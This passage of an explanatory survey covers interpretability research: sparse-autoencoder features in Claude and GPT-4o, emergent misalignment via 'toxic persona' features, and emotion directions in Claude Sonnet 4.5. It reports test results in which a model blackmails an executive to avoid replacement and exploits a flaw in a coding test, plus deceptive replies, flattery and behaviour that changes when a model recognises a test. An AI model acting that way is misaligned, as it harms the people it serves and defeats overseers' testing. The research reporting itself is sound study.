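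The cause of the improvement is harder to determine. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. Unlike the experiment with the student network, the experiment with people had no control for general learning. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles. If that group had improved as much, the particular concepts would have contributed little to the gain.

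Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that some of the world's best players can agree with AlphaZero more often after studying a few examples. With four players and no control group, it can't show that they learned 13 particular concepts, or even one, or that their play would improve in ordinary games.

### A concept that is hard to put into words

One of the clearest examples comes from a grandmaster who solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first and two afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero's line puts the bishop on g5 instead, where black can drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens black's king so much that in one variation white can later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn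 move, the same sacrifice loses.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move and, in one line, later sacrificed a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called that pawn move "not natural". Both puzzles use ideas that players already know, such as provoking a weakness or giving up material for a long-term advantage, so any novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them.

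Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description would fit many good chess moves. They also measured how the concept relates to human ones and found strong links to space and to recapturing pieces, but they acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Any description, in chess or elsewhere, has to use existing words, which makes a new concept sound like an old one.

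The student network provides the better evidence that a group of puzzles belongs together, since it learned more about new positions for a concept when it was trained on other positions for that concept than when it was trained on random ones. But the steering experiment used strategic themes that people had already labelled. Steering AlphaZero along the newly found directions would help show whether it uses them when it chooses a move.

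## Concepts found inside large language models

Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that players had no word for. Large language models pose the opposite difficulty, because nearly every human concept has a word somewhere in their training text. A model that predicts the next token has had "deceptive" and "sarcastic" as targets many times. But no target labels a passage as deceptive when a character in a novel lies, or a conversation as a test when it is one.

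Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes complete answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score, called the reward, is just a number, but it can mark a category indirectly. Suppose raters give frank answers 7 out of 10 on average and flattering ones 4. The rewards then carry information about flattery, much as the label "runway" carries information about airplanes. A flattery feature found in a finished assistant could therefore have come from either stage.

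### A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

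An SAE first computes how active each dictionary entry is:

f<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(w<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>)

Here x is the model's activations at one token, and w<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are numbers that the SAE learns for entry i. A negative b<sub>i</sub> acts as a threshold against interference. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon of five features, for example, a b<sub>i</sub> of −0.4 would reduce a true reading of 1 to 0.6 and the false readings of 0.31 to zero.

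The SAE then rebuilds x from the active entries. Training supplies no list of concepts. It penalises activity, so an entry is worth using only if its direction captures a pattern that recurs in the model's activations.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Entries | Dead entries | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
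| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dead entry is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a time, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. The active entries reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. The dictionary therefore misses up to 35% of the variation and any concepts represented there.

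Most features did not correspond to a single unit. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every unit in the earlier layers. Examining units one at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did in scene networks, would have missed most of these features.

One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the entry's activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, while weaker ones included text about other bridges and landmarks. The entry was also the most active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text.

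The ratings measure something like precision. Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased set of texts about a concept. The Wikipedia sentences are a basic and fairly easy check.

When the researchers held the entry at ten times its highest observed activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the entry affects the output, but at an activation far above those seen in ordinary text. Another experiment, in which they removed entries, gives better evidence that Sonnet uses them in normal operation. When asked to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Sonnet gives a higher probability to "Sacramento" than to "Albany". The five entries whose removal changed this difference most stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

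The prompt doesn't mention California, so Sonnet must have inferred it. The California entry was only the 97th most active on this prompt, so a list of the most active entries would have been a poor guide to what Sonnet relied on. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

### Errors in code

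Models often have to predict the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in pretraining, but programs rarely include a note marking the bug. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to function calls with invalid input, so it detects more than typos in code.

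The researchers then tested the entry's effect on a short Python session in which a function adds 1 and 2. When they held the entry at three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they held it at minus five times its maximum, Sonnet ignored a real bug and gave the answer 3. When they changed the end of the prompt slightly, Sonnet rewrote the function without the bug, though they warn that this result depends on the details of the prompt.

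The researchers labeled this entry "code error", but "an error message comes next" would fit many of the same examples. Error messages usually follow bugs in records of programming sessions, so either category would help a model predict the next token. The rewritten function suggests that the entry relates to the bug as well as the message. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that many other entries represent kinds of error, so this one may not cover the whole category.

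Another entry is easier to interpret because the researchers tested it on functions that were all named "bar", so the name alone can't explain its response. The entry responds when "bar" adds two numbers or calls a second function that adds them, but not when "bar" multiplies them. With the entry held at five times its maximum, Sonnet was given code that multiplies 1 by 2. It output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

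### Deception and flattery

Some of the entries that Templeton and colleagues found relate to behaviour that could make an assistant unsafe. In their example of deception, they asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet falsely replied that it had, although a transformer can't delete a word from the text it is processing. Just before this reply, an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. In ordinary text, this entry was most active on passages about characters in a quandary. When the researchers held it at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Activating an entry for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

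This doesn't show that Sonnet recognised its first reply as a lie. The entry's label comes from stories about dilemmas, and a request that the model cannot fulfil resembles a dilemma whether or not the answer is honest. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. An entry for deception is evidence that a model knows about lies, which it needs to do even to predict the text of a crime novel.

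The flattery entry responds to extravagant praise, such as courtiers addressing an emperor. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally pointed out that the saying is old. When the entry was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius. Separate entries respond to sarcastic praise and to "me too" agreement. AI researchers use "sycophancy" mainly for telling users what they want to hear, including when the users are wrong. This overlaps with lavish praise but is a different category, so a polite answer that fails to correct a mistake might not activate the flattery entry.

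A dictionary lets researchers find a category without having to think of it first. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted the role of the conflict entry. In a few cases, they also took the same few examples that had led them to an entry and built a direction by subtracting activations on the negative examples from activations on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. They add that these problems may arise only with so few examples.

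### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study a category that they had not set out to teach. Betley and colleagues had discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code (training the existing model a little further on a narrower set of examples) made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. The OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car repair, also produced it.

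The training examples contained bad answers to narrow questions, and none of those answers described the model as malicious. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before it answers, by rewarding wrong answers. The reward was only one number per answer, yet the model again became misaligned outside the field it was trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

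To find such a representation, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million entries on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then measured how active each entry was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 entries whose activity had increased most. They added each of these directions to the original GPT-4o in turn and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. These were the top four:

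| Entry | Label | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |

Subtracting these directions from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. This is stronger evidence than their scores on the test that selected them, because the ten best of 1,000 candidates will tend to look good on that test. The change in the toxic persona entry's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among the models Wang and colleagues examined. The entry became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but misaligned answers to the test questions appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code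 was bad.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect this way: a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and making a malicious one more active lowers the loss during fine-tuning because it raises the probability of bad advice. That character also produces other malicious behaviour, so the model behaves worse in general. The network of Saxe and colleagues briefly assigned other animals' properties to the salmon for a similar reason.

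"Toxic persona" may be the researchers' category rather than the model's. Wang and colleagues and another model, o3, chose the labels from the texts that activated each entry most, which has the same weakness as judging AlexNet's units by their top 60 images. Several other results suggest that the entry represents a character and not just toxic language. It responds strongly to prompts that tell a model to play a role in which it ignores its rules. Adding its direction makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and some of the misaligned versions of o3-mini referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

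The boundaries of the category are much less certain. Adding the toxic persona direction led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while adding the direction for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models each showed a different mixture of bad behaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of a single entry. The directions of the top sarcasm entries and the toxic persona entry are related, so the SAE may have split one broad tendency into several parts, or the model may combine several characters.

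Wang and colleagues caution that they knew which misbehaviour to look for and could produce it easily, and that their fine-tuning was brief. Finding a problem that nobody has noticed would be harder. They also say they have only a limited understanding of how the entries relate to behaviour.

A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models other than GPT-4o also form the category. It compared four models with public weights before and after similar fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features related to being an assistant became less active. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought the rates of misaligned models close to their original levels.

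To find out where these features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for related text. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the features originating in pretraining, but it can't prove that a model trained without such stories would lack them. Retraining a model with those stories removed from the data would test this more directly.

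### Emotion concepts in an assistant

Researchers can also start with a concept's name and look for the matching direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the model's activations across the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns that also occurred in emotionally neutral text.

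The number 171 therefore comes from the researchers' list and isn't a count of Sonnet 4.5's emotion categories. Some synonyms had very similar directions, and the researchers sorted all the directions into ten sensible groups. The strongest pattern among the directions separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and correlated with people's ratings at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

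Experiments without emotional words are more informative. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose, although the user sounded cheerful in both versions. The model must have combined the number with the rest of the message.

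The model's categories also differ from the obvious human ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly perpendicular set for those of the other speaker, rather than separate sets for the user and the assistant. The same directions worked when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two ordinary characters. This resembles Othello-GPT's division of discs into "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The results also suggest that the directions come mostly from learning to predict stories and conversations, rather than from training the assistant in particular.

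Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that the model would represent even while a character talks about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention their emotions. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary texts that activated the probe most had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training examples, and they did not count what it detected as a category of the model.

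### What the emotion directions change

To test whether the directions affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being chosen would rise to 77% with "blissful" and fall to 15% with "hostile".

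They then used two tests of misbehaviour. In one, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced, and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to write code that passes an impossible speed test, and can either admit failure or exploit a flaw in the test. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive and cheated on one of the coding tasks. The researchers changed the activations by 5% of their typical size.

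| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. These effects are large for such small changes, and they go in opposite directions, as expected from the labels. A general "bad mood" direction would not explain them, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

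The label "desperate" could still be too specific. Stories about desperate people usually involve urgency, a threat and few remaining options, and the direction may combine all of these. In the coding task, steering towards "desperate" produced more cheating without visible emotion in the model's text. "Under pressure to succeed by any means" would describe that behaviour about as well. Testing the direction on new stories in which people are calm under a deadline, or desperate with plenty of time, could separate these properties.

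Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their directions probably still carry some unwanted properties of the stories, and that many other representations must contribute to blackmail and cheating. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that depends on such directions and resembles how a person with an emotion behaves. They stress that the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

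Khan and colleagues found that removing emotion directions from small models barely affected how they judged sentiment, but a model can judge whether a tweet is positive from many other cues. Their result can't be compared directly with the larger effects of adding a direction, because adding and removing a direction are different tests and the models and tasks differ too much.

Some emotion features in language models correspond to categories that the training labels named. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined a multilingual model trained on sentences labeled neutral, joy, love, anger, fear or sadness. They found units that respond to the same emotion in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. This is evidence about how the model represents emotions across languages, but the study did not test whether the model needs those units.

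### Whether a conversation is a test

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail experiments on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished version never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. They attribute the difference to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises when it is being tested. The 22% and 72% in the table therefore come from the earlier version, which Anthropic went on to train further.

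Both pretraining and later training could encourage a model to form a category for artificial situations. Exam questions, puzzles and stories continue differently from real emails, so recognising an artificial situation helps the model predict the next token. Later training may reward particular behaviour in artificial scenarios, which would make it useful to recognise them even though no training target labels them as tests.

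However, the remark about Sonnet 4.5 concerns its behaviour, so it doesn't identify a direction or show what the model represents. The finished version might refuse to blackmail people because it takes the emails for a test, or because later training made it better behaved regardless. Comparing the two versions can't separate these explanations, since both awareness and conduct may have changed.

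A probe for whether a model represents a conversation as a test would be easy to misinterpret. Tests of AI systems often contain invented companies and improbable coincidences, so a probe trained on tests and real conversations might just detect fiction. "Invented", "artificial" and "designed to examine me" are different categories, but they mostly occur together in such data. To separate them, a researcher would need real conversations about strange events, stories that are not tests, and tests made from ordinary requests. If the probe still picked out the tests, "evaluation" would be a reasonable label for the direction it had found. The researcher would then have to intervene on that direction to show that the model uses it.

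### Concepts a model can put into words

The dictionary and the emotion directions do not show which of its concepts a model can report. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which proposed the Jacobian lens as a way to find these concepts. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input of a system changes each output. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages, over many contexts, the effects of activations on the model's eventual output, and so identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

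Averaging across many contexts should filter out coincidences. A pattern of activations might make the word "France" more likely in one sentence for reasons unrelated to the country, but it is unlikely to keep doing so in many others. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes it as lying in a band of the model's middle layers.

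The word "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing does not. Anthropic's summary gives the example of "France" in the J-space, which the model can use to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls "higher-order cognitive functions". Anthropic adds that the model does most things without the J-space, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

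Outside scrutiny of these results is still limited. Dehaene and Naccache based their commentary on several discussions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. It also concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

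The Jacobian lens takes its labels from the model's own output words instead of a researcher's reading of example texts. This removes one source of error, but a word can still describe a category poorly. "France" might stand for the country, its government or its football team, and only further tests could distinguish these meanings. A concept without its own word would be even harder to recognise, because it could show up only through the words it makes more likely. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues struggled to describe would probably be just as hard to describe in a language model.

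If Anthropic's summary is right, a model also relies on many categories that it can't report. The parts of speech that BERT needed to predict words are a plausible example, because Claude still wrote grammatically without the J-space. A model may well be able to explain what a noun is, but its explanation would draw on what it has read about grammar, which need not match the categories it uses to build a sentence. Even an entirely honest model would therefore give an incomplete answer if asked to list its concepts.

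A model that can report a concept won't necessarily mention it, either. In the coding experiment, the direction for "desperate" changed what Sonnet 4.5 did without leaving a visible trace in its text, even though "desperate" is an ordinary word. Comparing the emotion and persona directions with the J-space would show whether they belong to the part of the model that can be put into words. For any that don't, researchers would have to use methods that start from the activations, such as SAEs, and then name what they find.

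## How often networks form categories absent from their labels

Most of the units and directions described so far became well known because they were striking, so they can't show how common such categories are. Researchers have also counted systematically, covering a whole layer, a random sample of it or a fixed list of concepts. Their results range from 5% to 76%.

These counts come from the work on scene networks and CLIP and from four other studies. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the overlap measure that the same group later used on the airplane unit, and applied it to networks trained on many different tasks. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for parts such as wheels and heads in a network trained to find whole objects. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared a protein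 model with a biological database. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries from a language model.

| Study | What they counted | Criterion | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | Units in a scene network | A worker names an object common to the top 60 images | 141 of 256 (55%) |
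| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | The same units | Raters agree with an earlier description of any kind | 194 of 256 (76%) |
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | Sampled units in CLIP | The researchers can interpret the unit | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | Visual concepts, in a scene network | A unit overlaps the concept with an IoU of at least 4% | 93 of 1,825 (5%) |
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | Object parts | A group of units detects the part with an average precision above 30% | 34 of 105 (32%) |
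| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | Units, averaged over kinds of object | The unit marks the same part in 7 of its top 10 images | 18 of 256 (7%) |
| Simon and Zou | Units in one layer of a protein model | F1 above 0.5 for a database concept | at most 46 of 320 (14%) |
| Simon and Zou | SAE entries for one layer | The same | at most 2,548 of 10,240 (25%) |
| Simon and Zou | Database concepts | At least one SAE entry matches | at most 143 of 433 (33%) |
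| Zhang and colleagues | Sampled SAE entries in a language model | A written rule passes a test on new words | 26% of 150 |

### Why the counts differ so much

The top two rows concern the same layer of the same network. The figure rises from 55% to 76% because Zhou and colleagues counted only units for objects, while the later count also includes units for colours, textures and anything else that raters could recognise from a description.

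The table also mixes two kinds of rate: the share of units that a person can interpret, and the share of listed concepts for which the network has a unit. A layer could score 100% on the first and 1% on the second if all its units responded to lamps. Only the second rate makes sense for directions, because a layer has infinitely many of them and there is no total to divide by.

A list of concepts also limits what researchers can find. If a unit responds to something not on the list, the unit counts as a failure or receives the nearest available label. In one case, people described a unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the automatic method labeled it a crosswalk unit.

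Most counts also include categories that the training signal did name. The list used in *Network Dissection* has 468 scenes as well as objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, so the count for a scene network includes units that match its own labels. The captions used to train CLIP named many of its categories. The protein model is a clearer case because its only training targets are amino acids.

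Comparisons between networks are more dependable than the rates themselves. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changed the number of matching units in every network but not the networks' ranking.

### One measure, many training tasks

Bau and colleagues trained or collected versions of AlexNet with different training signals and measured the same layer in each. Some had learned from labelled scenes or objects. Ten others were self-supervised, meaning their targets came from the pictures or videos themselves. Their tasks included solving picture jigsaws, putting video frames in order, predicting the sound that goes with a frame, and colouring greyscale pictures.

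The network trained on 365 kinds of scene matched the largest number of different concepts. The self-supervised networks had many units for textures but relatively few for objects. So a network trained on human labels can form more unnamed object categories than one trained without labels, as long as objects help predict those labels.

The differences between the self-supervised networks fit this explanation. The network that predicted sounds formed some units for people and cars, both of which make noise. The network that coloured in grey pictures had almost no colour units. Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent whatever the task requires, but the colouring network also never received a colour picture as input, which may be enough to explain why it had so few colour units. The tasks also used different pictures and videos, so the training signal was not the only difference between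 the networks.

Several details of training matter too:

- Object and part units began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the scene photographs.
- Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of matching units.
- Removing dropout from the later layers produced more texture units and fewer object units.
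- Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of matches, although accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%.

The number of units also affects the rate. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of the layer to 768 units, it matched more concepts. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added hardly any. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number help to classify scenes. In either case, the share of units with their own concept falls as the layer grows, even if the network has as many categories as before.

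### Comparing units with random directions

The single units in a layer could match many concepts just because almost any combination of units would. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of the scene network's last convolutional layer.

For example, suppose one unit responds to lamps and another to beds. Rotating the pair by 45° gives one combination that responds to both and another that responds to the difference between them. Neither matches lamps or beds well, but the rotation loses no information, as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues.

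After a random rotation of all 256 units, the number of different concepts the layer matched fell by 80%. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. The matches therefore depend on the particular directions measured, not just on the layer as a whole. The fifth that remained is a useful baseline because it suggests that some of the original matches could be accidental.

The rotation lowers the number of units that match concepts but not the number of categories in the layer. A probe could still find the lamp direction in the rotated layer. A network trained with batch normalisation may likewise have few matching units because its categories lie along directions that involve many units. Counting units therefore underestimates the number of categories in any network that spreads them across many units.

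### Proteins and an outside check

Whether a unit "responds to lamps" is partly a matter of judgement. Categories in protein models can be checked more independently, because biologists have recorded the locations of many protein structures and functional sites in the Swiss-Prot database. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and Simon and Zou studied ESM-2, a model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in these chains. Its training targets did not mark which parts of a chain were binding sites, where the protein attaches to another molecule.

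They used a small version with six layers of 320 units. For each layer, they trained SAEs with 10,240 entries and compared both units and entries with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They scored each match by F1, which combines precision and recall, and counted it only if the score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The second set matters because each layer has over four million pairs of entries and concepts, and some would match by luck in any one set.

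At most 46 units in a layer matched a concept, compared with 2,548 SAE entries. Simon and Zou consider this strong evidence for superposition. Part of the difference arises because the SAE dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the layer has units. The share of entries that matched was 25%, less than twice the 14% share of units. The number of different concepts matched is better evidence, because it rose from 15 with units to 143 with SAE entries and many entries for the same concept cannot inflate it. The number of matching entries is a poor measure of the number of categories, since there were about 18 for every matched concept.

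The way Simon and Zou calculated recall also affects which entries count as detectors. One entry responds to just two of the several hundred amino acids in a region called a tyrosine recombinase domain, and it never responded anywhere else in the test proteins. The ordinary formula, which counts each amino acid separately, gives this entry a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02, so a researcher using it would have recorded the entry as a failure. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the entry responded anywhere in it, which gives a recall and an F1 of 1. Their choice is sensible, since two fixed positions are enough to identify the region.

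Some responses looked like false alarms only because the database was missing labels. One entry responded to a protein that had no Swiss-Prot label for a structure called a Nudix motif, although every other protein that strongly activated the entry had the label. A second database confirmed that the protein contained the motif. Fewer than 20% of entries across the layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts, but the rest may still be meaningful. Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 randomly chosen entries and use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each entry. The median correlation between the predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

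As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs on the result. These SAEs matched none of the biological concepts, so the 143 matches depend on what the model had learned. They still had hundreds of entries for individual amino acids, which the training signal does name, since they are the model's inputs and targets.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

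Language has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, so researchers often use another language model to judge SAE entries. The model writes a description of an entry from examples, then tries to pick out new examples that activate the entry. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size.

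In the larger models, the entries from random copies scored about as well as those from trained ones, so a high score can't show that the network learned the category. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual input to the trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell to about chance, which shows that the method needs at least some consistent structure.

A random transformer keeps that structure because it receives the same input numbers each time a token appears. Its activations for "Tuesday" resemble one another, so an SAE can give them an entry that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random models tended to respond to one token or a few. Entries from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, unlike those from random models.

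The model is trained to predict tokens, so a feature for "Tuesday" is a category that the training signal names. A count of "interpretable features" can include thousands of these. To find the unnamed categories, researchers would have to exclude features for single tokens and then check how many of the rest also appear in a random network. Simon and Zou's shuffled model passed a test of this kind because they looked for particular biological concepts rather than for anything describable.

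Researchers can also randomize the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some parts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. On a trained language model, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well when researchers used their dictionary entries to classify text or edit facts. Good scores on these tests therefore do not show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

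A dictionary may also miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, with some far more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Yet all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, close to the figure of at least 65% reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. The artificial features lay in random directions, and real ones may not, but the result shows that a dictionary can reproduce activations well and still be a poor basis for counting features.

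### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe may learn a category from its own training instead of detecting one that the network formed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be in class 7 and "run" in class 3. The network can't have learned these classes, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised which word belongs to which class.

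Giving each word one fixed random label is a harder control than giving every occurrence of the word a new one, because no probe could predict the new labels in unseen sentences. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its selectivity. Suppose two probes identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one reaches 71% on the control and the other 92%. The first has a selectivity of 26 points and the second only 5, so the first probe's result is much better evidence that the network itself represents parts of speech.

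The control rules out memorisation by the probe, but a count based on selective probes could still include properties the network does not use, such as tense in the networks Ravichander and colleagues studied.

### Descriptions tested on new examples

A description based on an entry's strongest examples may be wrong about its other examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. They used single tokens without context, so they could detect only categories that show in a word by itself. A language model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen entries, but only 26% of the entries had a rule with a balanced accuracy of at least 75% on new tokens.

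Broad rules can still score too well on this test, because balanced accuracy can be high when precision is low, as with the airplane unit. Zhang and colleagues found an entry for words that begin with "b" whose rule scored 0.93 on the test tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The entry also responded to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something closer to "b near the start".

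When a language model describes an entry wrongly, the description is usually too broad. If an entry responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and all the examples contain "Hello Tom", the model will probably describe it as an entry for "Tom". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this example and reports an informal check in which about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing descriptions on "hard negatives", inputs that nearly fit. For "Hello Tom", these would include sentences where "Tom" doesn't follow "Hello".

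### Object parts that did not appear

Few published studies report a systematic search that found little. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran one such search on a version of AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet pictures and then to locate 20 kinds of object. They looked for 105 object parts, such as a horse's ear or an airplane's wing. The training signals did not mark these parts, although ImageNet does have a class for car wheels.

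The researchers set up the test to favor the network. They ran it only on the area around each object, in pictures from its training data. For every unit and part, they trained a small correction that adjusted the position and size of the detected area. A search program then chose the best combination of units for each part. Without the correction, the best single units had a mean average precision of 6.1% (a score that falls when a detector misses parts or raises false alarms). The correction raised this to 19.0%, and combining units raised it to 24.2%.

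Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed 30%. With a different criterion, the number was much higher:

| Criterion | Parts found |
|---|---|
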